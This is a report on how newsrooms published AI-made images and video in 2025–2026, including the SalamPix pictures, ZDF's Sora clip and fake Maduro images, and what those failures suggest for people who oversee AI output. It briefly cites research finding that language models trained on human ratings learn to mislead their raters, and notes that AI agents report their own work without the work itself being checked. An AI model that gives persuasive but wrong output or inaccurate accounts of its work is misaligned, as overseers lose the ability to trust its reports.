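# What professional fact-checking failures reveal about human oversight of persuasive AI output

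## How fact-checkers test evidence and how people oversee AI output

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim, picture or recording is what it appears to be. Journalists, photo editors and human rights investigators do this for a living, and they now also have to catch synthetic evidence. Synthetic evidence is any image, video, recording, quotation, document or citation that someone made or altered with AI and offers as proof of something real. Trained checkers have sometimes accepted it as genuine.

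Many other people now do a job related to fact-checking, mostly without the training. They read what AI systems produce and decide whether to use it. Even people trained to doubt evidence can accept AI-made fakes. How well the people who approve AI output can be expected to do depends on why the professionals fail, and on whether the same causes affect someone approving a chatbot's answer or an AI-written program.

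### Who verifies

A verifier is a person whose job is to test whether material is authentic before anyone publishes or relies on it. Verifiers work in several kinds of organisation, and their working conditions differ considerably.

Fact-checking organisations mostly check claims that are already circulating. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (Wolfe and Mitra, 2024) describes investigators who watch online sources for misleading content, gather sources that support or refute it, and write up the result, while editors help choose the claims and review the text. Many of these organisations have signed the principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, promising to give their sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the check and to correct their mistakes openly.

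A newsroom verification desk usually works earlier, deciding whether an eyewitness video can go into a story. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises journalists to start by assuming that anything a member of the public has posted is inaccurate, or is somebody else's material with a new caption. Photo agencies sell pictures to many outlets, and the picture editors who buy them rely partly on the agency's checks, so one mistake at an agency can reach many front pages.

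Open-source investigators, whose work is often abbreviated as OSINT, establish facts from material that anyone can lawfully see, buy or request, such as posts, maps, satellite images and public records. Some of their findings end up in court, and the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) with the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for that use. The time available may range from months for an investigator preparing a war crimes case to minutes for a verification desk on the night of an air strike.

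### The five questions

What all these people try to establish is much the same. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a 2019 guide from a non-profit that trained journalists, reduces it to five questions:

1. Is this the original? A photograph of yesterday's flood may turn out to have illustrated an article about a different flood years ago.
2. Who is the source? That means the person who captured the material, who may not be the person who posted it. If a witness films something in Cairo and a friend in Paris uploads it, the source is in Cairo.
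3. What is the date? The time on a social media post is the time of upload, which can be years after the time of capture.
4. What is the place? Location tags can be wrong and anyone can change them, so verifiers compare buildings, roads and hills with maps and satellite pictures.
5. What was the motive? This is close to impossible to verify. The best a verifier can do is ask, and the answer may be untrue.

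First Draft starts with the original because the answers to its other questions depend on it. A verifier who has only a copy may carefully establish the date and author of the copy rather than those of the original.

But that first question seldom has a final answer. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy *found* online", because an earlier copy may have disappeared or been shared in private messages before anyone posted it publicly. So verifiers collect evidence that supports the same conclusion and try to be open about what is missing.

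The professional method relies heavily on an item's provenance, the record of where it came from, who made it and what they or others did to it on the way. None of the five questions is whether the item looks fake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between asking where something came from and asking how it looks.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* explains that provenance supplies facts about an item's history but leaves the reader to judge whether the item is true. A photograph with a flawless history can still carry a false caption. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, written by WITNESS staff, warns that footage may be fabricated even when it matches a real street.

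### Where people oversee AI output

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's output to approve, correct or reject it, or to train the system. Wolfe and Mitra show how close this is to verification. They classify information work by whether a human or a generative AI system produced the content, and whether a human or an AI system checks it. When a senior fact-checker reviews a junior colleague's draft, humans both produce and check the content. If a chatbot wrote the draft, the same fact-checker is an overseer. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, describes the change as one from author to validator.

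Some overseers rate a model's answers to questions, either by scoring each answer or by picking the better of two. Developers use these ratings to train the model further, so a rater's mistake can affect later answers as well as the one being rated.

Others review drafts and code. An editor reads an AI-written summary of a court ruling, or a programmer reads a change to a payroll system. The programmer has the advantage of being able to run the code, but a test covers only the cases that somebody thought of trying.

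The newest form of oversight is approving what an AI agent reports having done. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running programs and sending messages. When it finishes, it might report that it has repaired a fault, that the tests pass or that an invoice has gone out. An overseer who approves the work based on that report has judged only a description of it. Judging the work itself would mean opening the files and logs, and doing that thoroughly can take up much of the time the agent saved.

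The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

The two jobs differ in ways that could weaken the comparison. A verifier often doesn't know where an item came from, whereas an overseer usually knows it came from the model. But the overseer tends to lack the sources for the claims inside the output, such as the court ruling behind a legal citation or the log behind "the tests pass". Someone who plants a fake photograph also means to deceive, while a model can produce a wrong answer without anyone intending it. Finally, a newsroom can throw out a doubtful video and run the story without it, but an overseer who rejects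 an answer generally still needs one.

### Persuasive output and two kinds of error

Persuasive output is output that people accept whether or not it is correct. For example, a fluent, well-organised medical answer that includes a dose is persuasive if the reader would approve it as readily with a wrong dose as with the right one. The answer may well be right, but the reader's approval is not evidence that it is.

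To study this, researchers have to measure correctness, which is how often a model's output is right, separately from human approval, which is how often people judge it to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

A checker can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means accepting something fake or wrong, such as when a picture desk runs an AI-made image of an earthquake as a news photograph. False rejection means rejecting something real or right, such as when an editor drops genuine footage of a shelling because it looks too cinematic.

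Researchers more often write "false positive", but the phrase has opposite meanings in the two literatures. In audits of detection tools, which are programs that estimate whether AI made or altered an item, a positive result means "fake". A false positive in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) is therefore a real photograph that a tool flagged as AI-made, which is a false rejection. In Wen and colleagues' work, a positive judgement means "correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that a person approved, which is a false acceptance. The two false positive rates can't be compared directly because they measure opposite mistakes.

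How much either error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are fake or wrong before anyone checks them. If 10 of the 1,000 pictures reaching a desk in a week are fake, the base rate is 1 per cent.

Suppose the person at that desk sees 10 fake pictures and 990 genuine ones, and judges 90% of each correctly. The checker rejects 9 of the fakes but also 99 genuine pictures, so only 9 of the 108 rejections are right. Of the 892 accepted pictures, one is fake. If half of the 1,000 pictures were fake instead, the same checker with the same accuracy would be right in 450 of 500 rejections, and 50 of the 500 accepted pictures would be fake. An experiment with half fakes can therefore be very misleading about a desk where fakes are rare, and a low count of published fakes may reflect how rare fakes are more than good checking.

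### Beliefs, machines and missing records

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. An investigator who is sure that a certain army bombed a hospital may be less careful in checking a video that appears to show it. The bias also includes rejecting whatever contradicts the belief, according to GIJN's *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, a list of common mistakes compiled by researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat.

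Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's result and neglect evidence against it. An editor whose detection tool returns "probably authentic" might publish a photograph even though the shop signs are in the wrong language for the town in the caption. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes the bias as over-reliance on AI output and notes that the EU law mentions it by name. It can be hard to distinguish from confirmation bias. A programmer who approves an AI system's faulty bug fix may have trusted the system, or may have already believed that the bug was where the system placed it.

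A provenance gap is a missing or unchecked link in the record of where an item came from, which leaves the verifier to judge the item by its look or by trust in whoever supplied it. A striking photograph that reaches a newsroom through a messaging group, with no photographer's name, has a missing link. An AI-written briefing that cites a report nobody in the office has opened has an unchecked link, which somebody could have checked by opening the report.

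### Three suspected causes

Time pressure, confirmation bias and provenance gaps are obvious possible reasons for a verifier to accept a fake. The Bellingcat researchers' list includes a version of each: racing to be first, letting sympathies influence the work, and posting material without its original source. Warnings from experienced people are a good source of possible causes, but they aren't measurements, so all three remain hypotheses until tested.

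If time pressure is to blame, it is probably because people on a deadline drop the slow checks first. Tracing the original and phoning the source can take hours, while looking at the picture takes seconds. The same people should then wrongly accept more material when they have less time. If people with plenty of time make the same mistakes, deadlines can't be the main explanation. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that deadlines have a similar effect on journalists who use language models. House style is normally a sign that an editor has reviewed a text, and a hurried journalist may also trust a machine's imitation of it.

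Confirmation bias should skew checkers' errors towards what they expect, so that they accept fakes that fit their expectations and reject genuine items that don't. Carelessness would not skew errors in this way. OHCHR's advice that investigators develop several working hypotheses and favour none is a precaution against this bias.

If provenance gaps cause these failures, fact-checkers should accept false items mostly when nobody could trace the item or nobody tried, and supplying the missing record should reduce these errors. The two cases need different remedies, because better image labelling would help verifiers who can't find an image's origin but not those who never look for it.

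The three can also work together, since a deadline is a common reason for leaving a link unchecked. A fourth possibility is that the fake or wrong answer is too hard for the person judging it to detect. Someone with plenty of time, an open mind and access to every source can still approve a flawed proof.

No single kind of evidence is enough. Published corrections record mistakes made under real working conditions, and sometimes mention a deadline or a source that nobody checked. But they only include errors that someone noticed and admitted, and the explanation is the organisation's own. They also leave out the fakes that the same fact-checkers caught, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. Court rulings and retractions over AI-written text have the same limits, but they are more relevant to human oversight of AI because a person had usually approved the text.

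Interviewing verifiers and watching them work can show which checks they skip first when time is short. These methods are less effective at detecting confirmation bias, because people are bad at noticing it in themselves.

Experiments on recognising synthetic media can measure how often participants accept fakes and how often they reject real items. Researchers can also vary the time allowed or choose items that support a participant's political views. But if participants see only the images, with no information about where they came from, the experiment tests visual judgement more than verification. Audits of detection tools and provenance labels can establish whether these aids are reliable, but not how a tired editor responds to a wrong score.

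Experiments in which people judge AI answers are the most direct test of human oversight. Researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often people accept wrong ones. They can also vary the time limit, the access to sources or the help that a judge receives. The results are less certain to carry over to an office, because a paid participant with a set question has little to lose by approving a wrong answer and no colleague to ask.

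## News corrections after synthetic images and video were published

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the journalists who published synthetic images and video seem to have barely examined them. Some trusted the agency that supplied a picture. Others took material from the internet without finding out where it came from, and at one broadcaster somebody may have known that a clip was AI-made and used it anyway. The evidence comes from the outlets' corrections and statements and from follow-up work by reporters and fact-checkers, and it shows what happened much more clearly than why.

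### The SalamPix pictures

In early 2026, during the war between Iran and the US-Israeli coalition, European newsrooms published photographs from Iran by the Iranian picture agency SalamPix. Some turned out to be AI-made or altered. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reconstructs what happened for the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), which had run SalamPix pictures itself.

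According to Kaptur, a photography trade publication, the first doubts came from the Belgian agency Belga, which tipped off ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands. ANP examined the pictures' metadata (the technical information stored in an image file) and ran forensic checks. It found several signs that pictures were not authentic and blocked everything from SalamPix, about 1,000 images. ANP also warned RTL Nieuws, the news service of the Dutch broadcaster RTL, which had used three of the images on its website and in its app. RTL told readers which pictures it had removed and why.

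The German weekly *Der Spiegel* then found that it had published SalamPix pictures too. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* names nine more German outlets that *Der Spiegel* listed as affected, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the public broadcaster WDR and DW.

The pictures had reached these newsrooms in four steps:

1. An Iranian photographer fed pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards into the agency's system without labelling them, as the photographer later admitted. The Guards are a branch of Iran's armed forces with a large propaganda operation.
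2. SalamPix supplied Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca already knew SalamPix as a source, so nobody had to clear each new picture separately.
3. Abaca distributed the pictures to dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany and to ANP in the Netherlands. These agencies relied on Abaca's choice of suppliers.
4. *Der Spiegel* got its pictures from the German agencies and RTL from ANP. Both relied on agencies they regularly dealt with.

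According to Kaptur, agencies usually vet a source once and then treat whatever it sends as verified, so a picture may pass through three agencies without any of them checking the picture itself. Similarly, if one person approves an AI agent's work after reading only the agent's own report, and a colleague then approves it because the first person did, neither has checked the work.

Agencies work this way because of the number of images they receive. ANP receives about 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur. Looking at each for one minute would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 eight-hour shifts. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026.

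German law also accepts the practice through the "agency privilege", which generally lets a publisher rely on material from a recognised news agency without verifying it again. Kaptur traces the rule to about fifty years of case law and to the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning that publishers could not report promptly if they had to check everything themselves. The privilege ends once a publisher has a concrete reason to doubt the material, so a picture editor has a duty to act on suspicion but little legal reason to look for problems.

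How many of the pictures were synthetic is much less certain than the figure of 1,000 might suggest. ANP suspected some of the pictures and removed them all because it no longer trusted the supplier. *Der Spiegel* gave five suspicious pictures to Neuramancer, a German image forensics company, with these results:

- Neuramancer classified three as likely AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and a picture of an embassy building in Niger.
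- It found traces of the AI image tool Flux 2 in a fourth, which showed an explosion in Tehran. Such traces could come from a fully generated picture or from a real photograph that somebody had edited.
- It found nothing wrong with the fifth, a picture of Iranian schoolgirls.

The five pictures were the ones that had already aroused suspicion, not a random sample, so the share of suspect pictures among the rest could be far lower than four in five. The photographer's admission concerns where pictures came from, so it doesn't settle how they were made.

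DW's own examination also found visible faults. In a street scene that supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike on Tehran, the writing on a wall and a car belongs to no language, and the walls of a building bulge. In another picture, with a caption dated 8 January 2026, a gunman wears two different shoes and part of his hand is missing. Nonsense lettering is hard to explain in an untouched photograph. But DW's staff found these faults after learning that the supplier was suspect, and it's much easier to find faults in a picture you already think is fake. An editor choosing from thousands of thumbnails might not have noticed them.

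The problem may also predate the war. DW's fact-checkers found deformed fingers and misaligned windows in a SalamPix picture that supposedly showed a protest in Mahabad in November 2022, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found irregularities in other older pictures. If SalamPix distributed the Mahabad picture at the time of the protest, the picture went unchallenged for more than three years.

This route does not depend on generative AI either. Kaptur recalls that in 2008 the Revolutionary Guards got a doctored photograph of a missile launch onto front pages worldwide through the French agency AFP. The photograph had an extra rocket added to hide a misfire, and *The New York Times* exposed it within a day. Better image generators presumably make such fakes easier to make and harder to spot, but the agencies already trusted known suppliers before those tools existed.

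After ANP's discovery, the German agencies blocked SalamPix, and many agencies sent customers "kill notices", instructions to withdraw a picture. DW removed every SalamPix image and put a correction under each article it had changed. Blocking every picture from a supplier is quick and safe, but it probably rejects some authentic ones, perhaps including the schoolgirls' picture. Such mistakes mattered because people were also dismissing authentic photographs of the war as fake, as Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe.

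Newsrooms had counted on picture agencies to verify the images, and the two still disagree about who should make the final check. Kaptur reports that some German magazines have asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake that gets through. The German picture agencies' association (BVPA) responded with a position paper, *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), which calls a complete guarantee for every image unrealistic. Agencies also check origin, metadata and plausibility, but the paper treats verification as a central task of the newsrooms' picture desks and leaves the decision to publish with them.

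A ban on AI images doesn't solve this. The news agency dpa, which is behind Picture Alliance, generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in news (dpa, 2026), but can only apply this rule to material it knows or suspects is synthetic.

### ZDF's Sora clip

On 15 February 2026, the German public broadcaster ZDF showed an AI-made video that had not come through a news agency. The video appeared in a report on the evening news programme *heute journal* about families' fear of raids by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It shows supposed ICE officers separating a mother from her children, and it bore the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. heise online's *ZDF* lists further warning signs, such as an invented official crest and a generic uniform.

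A second clip was genuine but had nothing to do with ICE. It showed a police officer in Florida leading away a teenager who had threatened a school shooting in 2022.

ZDF first broadcast a longer version of the report, which nobody has disputed. The problem arose two days later, in a version adapted for *heute journal*. According to the broadcaster's account in heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*, the New York correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, adapted the report and used two video scenes from the internet.

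ZDF's explanation of the AI clip changed several times within a week:

- On Monday 16 February, ZDF called it a technical error. The AI images should have carried a label, which had supposedly got lost when staff transferred the report.
- A spokesperson then told heise online that the report was about a climate of fear created by both real and AI-generated images, and regretted that the difference had not been clear enough. The presenter had indeed said of ICE videos online, "Not all of them are real, but very many are." The report itself didn't discuss fakes. Its narration over the AI clip was about officers taking children from their parents.
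- On Tuesday, ZDF apologised and withdrew the report. It said that its rules did not allow the AI sequence without a label and context, and that the other clip came from 2022.
- On Friday, ZDF recalled Albrecht. It also said that the *heute journal* editors should have noticed the AI sequence when they approved the report. In a passage quoted by Brussels Signal (2026), ZDF admitted that nobody had reviewed the other scene and its origin as journalistic standards require.

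These explanations describe different kinds of failure. A person who examines a synthetic clip and concludes that it is real has been deceived. A person who never examines the clip accepts it as real without judging it. A person who knows that the clip is synthetic but shows it without a label hasn't accepted anything false, although the audience may.

The Florida clip is the clearest case, since ZDF admits that nobody checked it. The editors who approved the report probably didn't look closely either, because the watermark was visible. It is harder to say whether Albrecht knew that the Sora clip was AI-made. ZDF's first two explanations only make sense if somebody at the broadcaster knew, and its Friday statement doesn't settle the question. Statement's *AI Scandal at ZDF Exposes German Public Media’s US Bias* (2026) cites internal recordings of a staff meeting as evidence that the clip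 was included deliberately. Statement is a partisan outlet, so its report would need confirmation from elsewhere. Still, deception is the least likely of the three explanations, because the clip carried its maker's watermark.

Confirmation bias might explain why the clip seemed suitable. Briegleb, in *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, a commentary for heise online, suspects that ZDF used it because crying mothers and children fitted the story so well. That is plausible, but it is one commentator's guess about other people's motives. Whether time pressure contributed is hard to judge, because ZDF has not explained why the report had to change or who approved the new version. Its editor-in-chief, Bettina Schausten, later said that the mistake could easily have been avoided, according to osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive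 Verification Overhaul*.

ZDF already had a rule and a warning. Its guidelines banned AI images of people or political events from the news unless the report was about AI fakes, according to Particle News' *ZDF Apologizes On Air for AI Clip and Misdated Video*, a machine-written summary. In January, AFP's fact-checkers had also found that ZDF had carried an AI-made image of Nicolás Maduro, according to The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images*. ZDF has since promised to document the origin of every video frame and to revise how it approves reports, according to Particle News' *ZDF Re-Elects Norbert Himmler as Intendant With Strong Council Vote*. This documentation would have helped with both clips if the approving editors had read it.

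### The Maduro images

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. People immediately wanted pictures, and AI users supplied them. One of them, Ian Weber, cropped the Google Gemini watermark out of a fake image and posted it on X about 20 minutes after President Trump announced the capture, according to Ground News' *Viral Image of Nicolás Maduro Being Led Away From Plane Isn’t Real* (2026).

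Two months before the SalamPix affair, photo agencies distributed another fake, which showed Maduro in handcuffs. Particle News' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review*, also machine-written, gives the fullest account. The American agency Polaris supplied the picture to ddp without an AI label, and the newspaper *Berliner Morgenpost* published it, crediting both agencies. ddp was part of the supply chain in both cases.

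AFP's analysts exposed the handcuff picture as fake. One tool gave an 84% likelihood that it was AI-made, and another detected strong evidence of manipulation. The analysts also saw that a soldier's little finger was missing and that Maduro's bloody shirt lay over a largely clean undershirt. The newspaper deleted the picture and apologised, and ddp withdrew it, all in less than a week. By 9 January, Polaris still had not explained where the picture came from.

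An editor could have checked the picture without any software by looking for it on Trump's and the US government's accounts. Myth Detector's *Another Fabricated Photo of Nicolás Maduro’s Arrest Circulates* examined what appears to be the same picture, which was on Facebook by 3 or 4 January, and noted that neither Trump's accounts nor the government's had published anything like it. Other fact-checkers, including PolitiFact (2026) and the European Broadcasting Union in EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), were giving general warnings about fake pictures of the capture. An editor who had seen such a warning had good reason to ask Polaris for the photographer's name.

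*AI Images of Nicolás Maduro’s Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets*, from the south-eastern European fact-checking network SEE Check, found several websites that ran Weber's image while questioning whether it was authentic. Their editors had not been fooled, but they still gave the picture a larger audience.

In March, at least six Taiwanese outlets used a different image, which seemed to be security camera footage of Maduro in a solitary cell, with articles claiming that he was shouting in his cell at night. Colombia Check, a fact-checking organisation, had shown in January that the image was not authentic. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, documented the outlets' use of the image in *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* and confirmed that it was synthetic by detecting SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add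 to their output.

The outlets' other evidence came from unnamed sources, so the image may have made a weak story look better supported than it was. A search for earlier fact-checks could have prevented the error. Breaking news is a poor excuse for missing a debunking that had been public for two months, though the newsrooms may have been rushed for other reasons.

### The Afghanistan earthquake and the portrait of Alex Pretti

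An earthquake killed more than 800 people in eastern Afghanistan on 31 August 2025. Five large British news outlets illustrated their coverage with one or both of two images of ruined buildings below mountains at night. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported on 12 September in *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets were likely made* (2025) that both were very likely AI-made. It had looked them up in Google Lens, a free image search, where the "about this image" tab described both as "made with Google AI".

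That label means only that a Google AI tool created, edited or processed an image. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the watermark further and thought the images were most likely entirely AI-generated. Full Fact still allowed that parts of them might show real damage.

The case involves both kinds of provenance gap. Full Fact could not find the original source of the images. The Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News had posted them within hours of the earthquake, but Full Fact couldn't establish whether it had got them from somebody else. An editor who had tried to trace the images would probably have failed too, but could still have looked them up, which takes a few clicks, or left them out.

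MailOnline originally credited the images to X, but its correction attributed them to "an established Afghan news website". If the correction is right, MailOnline trusted a news organisation much as the German papers trusted their agencies, but without a contract or prior vetting by an agency.

The American news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, showed a portrait of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis, without knowing that somebody had used AI to make him look more attractive. It later corrected the image quietly, according to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Pretti and his death were real, so confirming the story would not have exposed the alteration. A producer would have had to compare the portrait with an unaltered photograph.

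### Which causes fit the cases

The table sorts the cases by the cause that best fits the published accounts. Other causes may have contributed to any of them.

| Suspected main cause | Case | Missing check | Who exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in a supplier | SalamPix pictures | Origin of each picture | Belga and ANP | About two months for a picture from January; possibly years for others |
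| Trust in a supplier | Maduro in handcuffs | Photographer and origin | AFP | Less than a week |
| Origin missing, and no image search | Afghanistan earthquake | Original source, watermark | Full Fact | Up to 12 days |
| Origin not checked | ZDF's Florida clip | Date and place | Unclear | Two days |
| Origin not checked | Maduro in a cell, Taiwan | Earlier fact-checks | Colombia Check, then Annie Lab | Fact-check already two months old |
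| Origin not checked | Portrait of Alex Pretti | Comparison with other photographs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Not looking, or knowing and not labelling | ZDF's Sora clip | Visible watermark, label | Unclear | One day to the first correction, five to the fullest account |

Nearly all of these cases involved gaps in provenance, most of which somebody could have checked. This is fairly good evidence that the checks were missing, but weaker evidence that they would have exposed the fakes, because a dishonest supplier can invent a photographer as easily as a picture.

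The table has no separate row for time pressure, though it probably contributed to the first Maduro pictures and to the coverage of the earthquake. Kaptur argues that in wartime editors need pictures within minutes and the usual checks loosen. That may explain why a news desk published a SalamPix picture on the night it arrived, but not why the picture stayed online for weeks after the urgency had passed. Newsrooms seldom have a reason to recheck what they have published until somebody complains.

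Confirmation bias is even harder to identify. The ZDF clip matched the story's point and the cell image matched the claims about Maduro's distress, but this doesn't by itself show bias, because journalists routinely choose pictures, including genuine ones, to match their stories. To separate bias from ordinary picture selection, a researcher would need to know which pictures the same editors had rejected.

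### What the corrections leave out

Even the published corrections are incomplete. *The Times* and *The Sun* removed the earthquake images without telling readers, so a count of correction notes would include only three of the five British outlets. The *Daily Express* added a note, but one of the images was still at the top of its live feed when Full Fact published its article.

Undiscovered errors are a bigger gap. In *Image Market*, a survey of the German picture trade, Bauernschmitt (2026) asked image buyers whether they or their publication had ever unintentionally published AI-generated pictures or video. Of the 225 who answered, 23.6% (about 53 people) said yes, up from 18.6% of 226 a year earlier.

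Kaptur cites the result as a share of "media outlets", but only about half of the image buyers worked in journalism, and many of the others worked in advertising or public relations. The rise is weak evidence of a trend. The question was whether it had *ever* happened, so the share should tend to grow over time even if mistakes become no more frequent. A five-point difference between two groups of this size could also easily be due to chance.

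The share of respondents who reported an unintended publication is more informative than the trend. The survey may have missed some cases, because people can report an unintended publication only after discovering it. It closed on 28 February, days before ANP's action against SalamPix became public, so an editor who had run SalamPix pictures in good faith would have answered no. The share may also be too high, because the respondents were volunteers recruited through trade associations, and people with a bad experience of AI images may have been more willing to take part. dpa Picture Alliance, one of the agencies that distributed the SalamPix pictures, sponsored the survey.

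The agencies' own figures similarly miss undetected fakes. Twelve agencies told Bauernschmitt that they held 20.7 million digital images, of which 3,050, or 0.015%, were AI-generated. Any undetected SalamPix fakes would have been counted as photographs, which weakens Kaptur's inference from these figures that the agencies are the cleanest part of the chain.

Corrections also contain no record of successful checks. DW received 140,000 images a day from agencies, or more than 8 million in January and February 2026. Dividing its known fakes by that total would give a tiny but meaningless error rate, because nobody examined most of those images and DW published only a fraction of them. The useful figure would be the number of fakes its editors stopped.

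The causes that outlets give for their errors need even more caution. ZDF first blamed a technical fault in the transfer of a label, and a researcher classifying the case on the Monday would have recorded that as the cause. By Friday, ZDF was describing a breach of its rules and a check that nobody had made. ZDF was under unusual public scrutiny, and a less prominent outlet might never have had to revise its first explanation. It is also easier for editors to admit that they worked too fast than that they wanted the material to be true.

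Most of the people who erred were picture editors, correspondents and producers, for whom verification is only part of the job. Specialist fact-checkers appear mainly as the people who found the mistakes, and no fact-checking organisation accepted a synthetic image in any of the seven cases. That is not evidence that fact-checkers rarely err, since the cases were chosen because newsrooms had failed, and a fact-checker's mistake would be found only if someone else rechecked the verdict.

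DW comes closest to a fact-checking failure, because it has its own fact-checking team and still published the SalamPix pictures. But the pictures came in through the ordinary agency feed, and Baig and Kietzmann describe the team examining them only after the Dutch reports had appeared.

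## How journalists and open-source investigators verify material under pressure

Journalists developed most open-source checks to catch real pictures with false captions. Such a picture has an original, and whoever finds it can show that the caption is wrong. An AI-made picture may have no original, which weakens some checks much more than others.

### Checking one photograph

Imagine that an unknown account posts a photograph on 12 June. According to the caption, it shows a bridge on fire in a river town after an air strike at four o'clock that afternoon.

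A verifier would start by looking for the earliest copy, searching several platforms for the town and the event, sorting the results by time and following reposts back to the first account. Gazis and colleagues add that the pattern of reposts can show whether accounts are acting together. If the photograph turns up in a post from 2023, the caption is false and the check is finished. If nothing older turns up, the picture may be new and genuine, or it may have just been generated. David Puente, who runs the fact-checking project at the Italian online newspaper *Open*, says in Adnkronos' *Fact-Checkers Battle AI-Generated Hoaxes with Fewer Tools, Greater Stakes* (2025) that generated images have no recognisable primary source, so there is almost no way to trace "patient zero".

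The next step is a reverse image search, which looks for pictures that resemble the one the verifier uploads. Finding no match is stronger evidence that a picture is genuine when most fakes are recycled pictures than when most are AI-made. Suppose a desk receives 100 doubtful pictures, of which 60 are genuine, 30 are recycled and 10 are AI-made, and the search finds the originals of 24 recycled ones. Of the 76 pictures left, 16 are fake, so the share of fakes has fallen from 40% to 21%. If 10 were recycled and 30 were AI-made, a search that caught the same proportion of recycled pictures would remove 8, and 32 of the remaining 92, or 35%, would be fake.

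The search is more useful when the fake is based on a real picture. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, by the Dutch investigator Henk van Ess, describes a video that supposedly showed an Israeli missile hitting Evin Prison in Iran but was generated from a 2023 photograph. A verifier can expose the video by finding that photograph, but only if a search engine has indexed it.

A supposed match can also be wrong. Puente recalls that Grok, the chatbot on X, identified a recent photograph from Gaza as a picture of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. The mistake went viral, and people dismissed a genuine picture as recycled. A verifier who asked to see the 2014 picture would have discovered that it didn't exist.

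If the searches find nothing, the verifier tries to match the bridge, the church tower and the hills behind them with maps and satellite pictures. This works well on recycled material because it often reveals the true location. Puente mentions Russian videos supposedly showing flags on buildings in Odesa that were filmed in Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east. A wholly generated bridge has no true location, and the verifier can spend hours looking for one. Failing to find it still proves little, since many real bridges are missing from street-level imagery.

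If the generator started from a real photograph of the bridge, the landmarks will match, perhaps too closely. GIJN lists the Evin video's close match to the older photograph as one of the clues against its authenticity, because a street filmed two years later should have different cars and different leaves on the trees.

Shadows give a rough date and time. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. If a caption says a picture was taken in a town at 36 degrees north at four in the afternoon, solar time, on 12 June, a six-metre lamp post should cast a shadow of about eight metres. At noon the shadow would be less than a metre and a half, so a shadow that short would contradict the caption. An eight-metre shadow would be consistent with the caption but wouldn't confirm it, because the sun follows almost the same path at the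 end of June and on the same date in other years. Weather records can narrow down the date a little, for example by ruling out a day when it rained throughout if the street in the picture is dry.

AI image generators don't calculate where the sun is, so one person's shadow may point left and another's right. GIJN advises drawing lines from the light source past the tops of objects to the ends of their shadows. Inconsistent shadows are a good reason to doubt an image. But a fake made from a real photograph can keep the photograph's correct shadows. It may also keep signs of when the photograph was taken. The Evin video, for example, showed leafless shrubs although it was supposedly filmed in summer.

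Finally, the verifier contacts the uploader and asks for the original file, the pictures taken just before and after, and an account of where the photographer stood. The original file matters because, as Puente points out, re-recording a video from a screen removes the technical traces that AI generators leave. Extra pictures from the same person are weaker evidence than they used to be. Van Ess fabricated a political scandal, with news anchors, protest footage and an invented mayor, in 28 minutes for eight dollars.

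Pictures from someone unconnected to the uploader are much better evidence. Matthew Wright, a computer scientist who helped write a handbook on deepfakes for journalists, says that most videos of events have counterparts from other viewpoints. In the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), he recommends slowing down, looking for other sources and asking the person shown before analysing the file itself.

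Journalists can't always verify a recording by asking the person in it. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal denied it, but a guilty person would probably have denied it too, and a sound recording has no landmarks or shadows to check. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), the police consulted two forensic experts and the FBI. A disgruntled employee had made the recording with a voice-cloning tool. Several local outlets had correctly called the clip unverified, but reporters still went to Pikesville to interview parents, which spread the accusation further.

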